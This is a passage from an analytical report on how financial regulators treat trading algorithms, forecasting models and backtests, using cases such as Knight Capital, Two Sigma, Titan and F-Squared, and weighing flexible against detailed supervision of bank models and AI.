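4. The firm must be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders at once, which traders call a kill switch.
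5. Each year, the firm assesses and validates its algorithms, governance and emergency plans, and writes a report that senior management approves. It also tests its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The limits on first deployment resemble the small-capital stage of a live trial, but the firm chooses them, and the regulation doesn't require a set period of good performance before the firm raises them. The tests have to show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets, but they don't have to show that its forecasts are accurate.

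Suppose a fund's forecaster has lost its predictive advantage, and the fund now loses 0.3% a month to spreads and fees. If its orders are all of normal size and close to the market price, it will lose about 3.5% a year without triggering an alert, and it can still pass the yearly assessment. The testing requirements also exclude algorithms that only choose what to buy or sell and leave people to execute the orders by hand, so a fund that ranks shares by computer once a month and gives its traders a list can be exempt.

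The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or their clients, to have automatic controls that reject orders above set credit or capital limits and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

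The SEC's first case under the rule, against the broker Knight Capital, illustrates the rule's purpose, though it involved no forecast. On August 1, 2012, Knight installed new software on its order system but missed one server, where old code started running again. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty. A limit on the firm's total exposure could have prevented most of the loss by stopping the orders within minutes.

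The losses of August 2007 would have been much harder for either regime to prevent. Khandani and Lo's simulated rule lost money for three days without placing a faulty order. Position limits could have kept leverage lower if a firm had set them with such a week in mind. But RTS 6 bases its volume tests on the firm's own past activity, which doesn't show how many other funds hold the same shares.

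Supervisors have been checking whether firms follow these procedures. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, published a review of controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found weaknesses in some firms' yearly self-assessments and documentation. Better paperwork would help a supervisor trace a runaway algorithm, but the FCA assessed firms against RTS 6, so its review has the same focus on orderly trading as the regulation.

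### When the approved model is not the one that trades

Evidence about a model's accuracy is useful only if the firm trades with that same model. According to a January 2025 SEC order against Two Sigma, a New York manager of quantitative funds, staff had recognised by March 2019 that people could change some of the firm's investment models without proper control, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

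The changes affected settings meant to stop new models from duplicating existing ones. Duplication affects risk as well as accuracy. If a fund divides its money equally between two unrelated, equally volatile models, its volatility is about 29% lower than with one model. If the second model duplicates the first without the fund knowing, the reduction disappears, and twice as much money as the fund intended depends on one forecast.

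The changes helped some of Two Sigma's funds and accounts and hurt others. The firm repaid $165 million to those that were hurt and agreed to a $90 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC argued that an adviser who knows about such a weakness has a duty to its clients to address it, and that the firm lacked adequate written procedures and supervision. It did not claim that the forecasts had been poorly tested.

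The 2011 bank guidance included the same control. It asked banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change for audit. The guidance did not apply to Two Sigma, which is not a bank, and the 2026 version no longer states the control explicitly. RTS 6 requires firms to review any material change to a trading system, but again the aim is to prevent disorderly trading.

### Showing a backtest to clients

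The SEC's marketing rule is the one in this group that deals directly with simulated track records. The SEC adopted it in December 2020, and advisers have had to comply since November 2022. It treats as hypothetical any performance that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, which includes backtests, model portfolios and projected returns. An adviser can include such figures in an advertisement only if three conditions hold:

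- The adviser has procedures to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely financial situation and goals of the intended audience.
- It gives readers enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation.
- It gives them enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on hypothetical results, or offers to provide this if they are investors in a private fund.

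An advertisement that shows returns before fees must normally show them after fees too. The SEC gave backtests special treatment because an adviser can optimise a strategy with hindsight and then take credit for its results. It expected that advisers would generally be unable to meet the conditions for using backtests in advertisements aimed at the general public.

In the first enforcement case, in August 2023, the SEC charged Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser with a mobile app for ordinary investors. Titan had advertised an annualized return of 2,700% on its cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that three weeks of hypothetical results would continue for a year, without telling readers. That return is equivalent to a gain of about 21% every three weeks, compounded. An asset with a volatility of 80% a year and an average return of zero has about a one in seven chance of gaining that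 much in three weeks. Titan paid a penalty of $850,000 and gave up about $190,000 plus interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

In an older case, F-Squared Investments sold a strategy based on exchange-traded funds and advertised a seven-year backtest as the result of real trading. The backtest also had a look-ahead error. It applied each trading signal a week too early, so the simulated fund traded before the price changes that triggered the trades. The SEC said this inflated the results by about 350%. In December 2014 F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million. The SEC used general anti-fraud rules because the marketing rule did not exist yet. The case was clear because F-Squared had falsely claimed the record was real. If the backtest had been labelled as such, the calculation error alone would have been harder for a client to discover or a regulator to punish.

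The "criteria and assumptions" that an adviser must disclose could include the number of trials, but the rule does not explicitly require that number. An adviser who tried 1,000 strategies can describe the winner's rules accurately, list its assumptions, warn that hypothetical results have limits and never mention the other 999. Readers of that advertisement could not calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. The adviser also does not have to say that live results typically fall far short of backtests, as Suhonen and his co-authors found for bank strategies, although this would tell a buyer more than a standard warning that past results may not repeat.

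The rule also does not treat a backtest as an advertisement if an adviser sends it in answer to an unsolicited request or shows it one-on-one to a private fund investor. It covers advisers registered with the SEC, so it does not apply to a bank that sells a strategy as a dealer, as the banks in Suhonen's sample did. General rules against fraud still apply in all these cases.

### Which failures the rules would catch

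| Why a historical split misleads | Bank guidance | Trading rules | Marketing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market changes | Monitoring against outcomes, as often as the bank sees fit in the US | Alerts about orders, not forecasts | General explanation of limits |
| Someone picked the best of many trials | Independent review, without a count of trials | Nothing | Explanation of criteria, without a count of trials |
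| The test used future information | Review of data quality, possibly a test on a later period | Nothing | Ban on misleading claims |
| The firm's trades, or others', move prices | Combined risk of the bank's own models | Limits on orders and positions | General explanation of risks |
| The forecast is overconfident | Understanding of the model's limits | Position limits that the firm sets | General explanation of risks |

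Regulators' requirements cover selection among many trials less than any other failure, though it is one of the easiest to record from now on. A bank or adviser could log every backtest automatically, as Gencay's system does. A rule would then only need to require firms to report the number of trials with the result. The count would miss other people's trials, but a reviewer who knows of 200 trials can set a hurdle for the result instead of having to trust the developer.

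Crowding is the failure a single firm can do least about. In their 2026 guidance, regulators ask a bank to consider what its models have in common, such as data or methods, but a bank cannot see its competitors' models. A supervisor could, in principle, compare many firms' positions, much as Barton and colleagues could see accounts on their platform crowding into one token.

The trading rules do not mention look-ahead bias in language models, and the 2026 bank guidance excludes the models in which it is worst. Examiners can still ask firms to compare a model's results before and after its training cutoff.

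### How much should be left to judgement?

The case for flexible guidance starts with how examiners used the old version. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, writes that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many people found it too prescriptive but unclear in important places. A bank that put its effort into documents to satisfy examiners could have less left for the models that could cause it the most harm.

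Uniform tests also work poorly for small banks. A bank with 2,000 loans can detect within a year that its default rate has doubled from the forecast rate of 3.6%. A bank with 100 loans would expect about four defaults at the forecast rate. If it raises an alarm at eight or more, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, it will detect the doubling only 43% of the time. A compulsory yearly test would cost the small bank about as much as the large one and give it far less information.

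The other common argument against detailed rules is the pace of technology. Supervisors have signalled that generative and agentic AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance, as Stanley (2026) describes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. A detailed test written in 2023, for example, might have focused on masking company names, which later research found to be an incomplete remedy. Stanley argues that banks are still responsible for the risks when there is no guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

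Critics object that flexibility leaves the hardest questions to the firms with the least interest in asking them. An article in American Banker argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. This is risky because, as the 2011 guidance warned, users rarely challenge a model whose results favour them. Even at Two Sigma, whose whole business depended on its models, staff knew about the weakness in the firm's controls for more than four years before the firm fixed it.

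An examiner who must show that a practice is unsafe has the strongest evidence after it causes losses, which can take years for a loan book or a slow trading strategy. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was mainly concerned about cyber risks, but the same limits affect an examiner who finds a poorly monitored forecaster. Regulators were also becoming more worried that month, and six people familiar with the matter described stronger efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

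The arguments for flexibility are convincing on how much testing a model needs, but much less convincing on whether a firm should keep the records that make testing possible. The small bank above gains little from a formal yearly test, but it would be almost no burden to save each forecast with its date, the model version and the eventual outcome. After five years the bank would have records of 500 loans, and an alarm at 26 or more defaults would catch the doubling about 97% of the time. Requiring these records would also answer part of Davis Polk's complaint, since examiners have little room for interpretation when checking whether a log exists.
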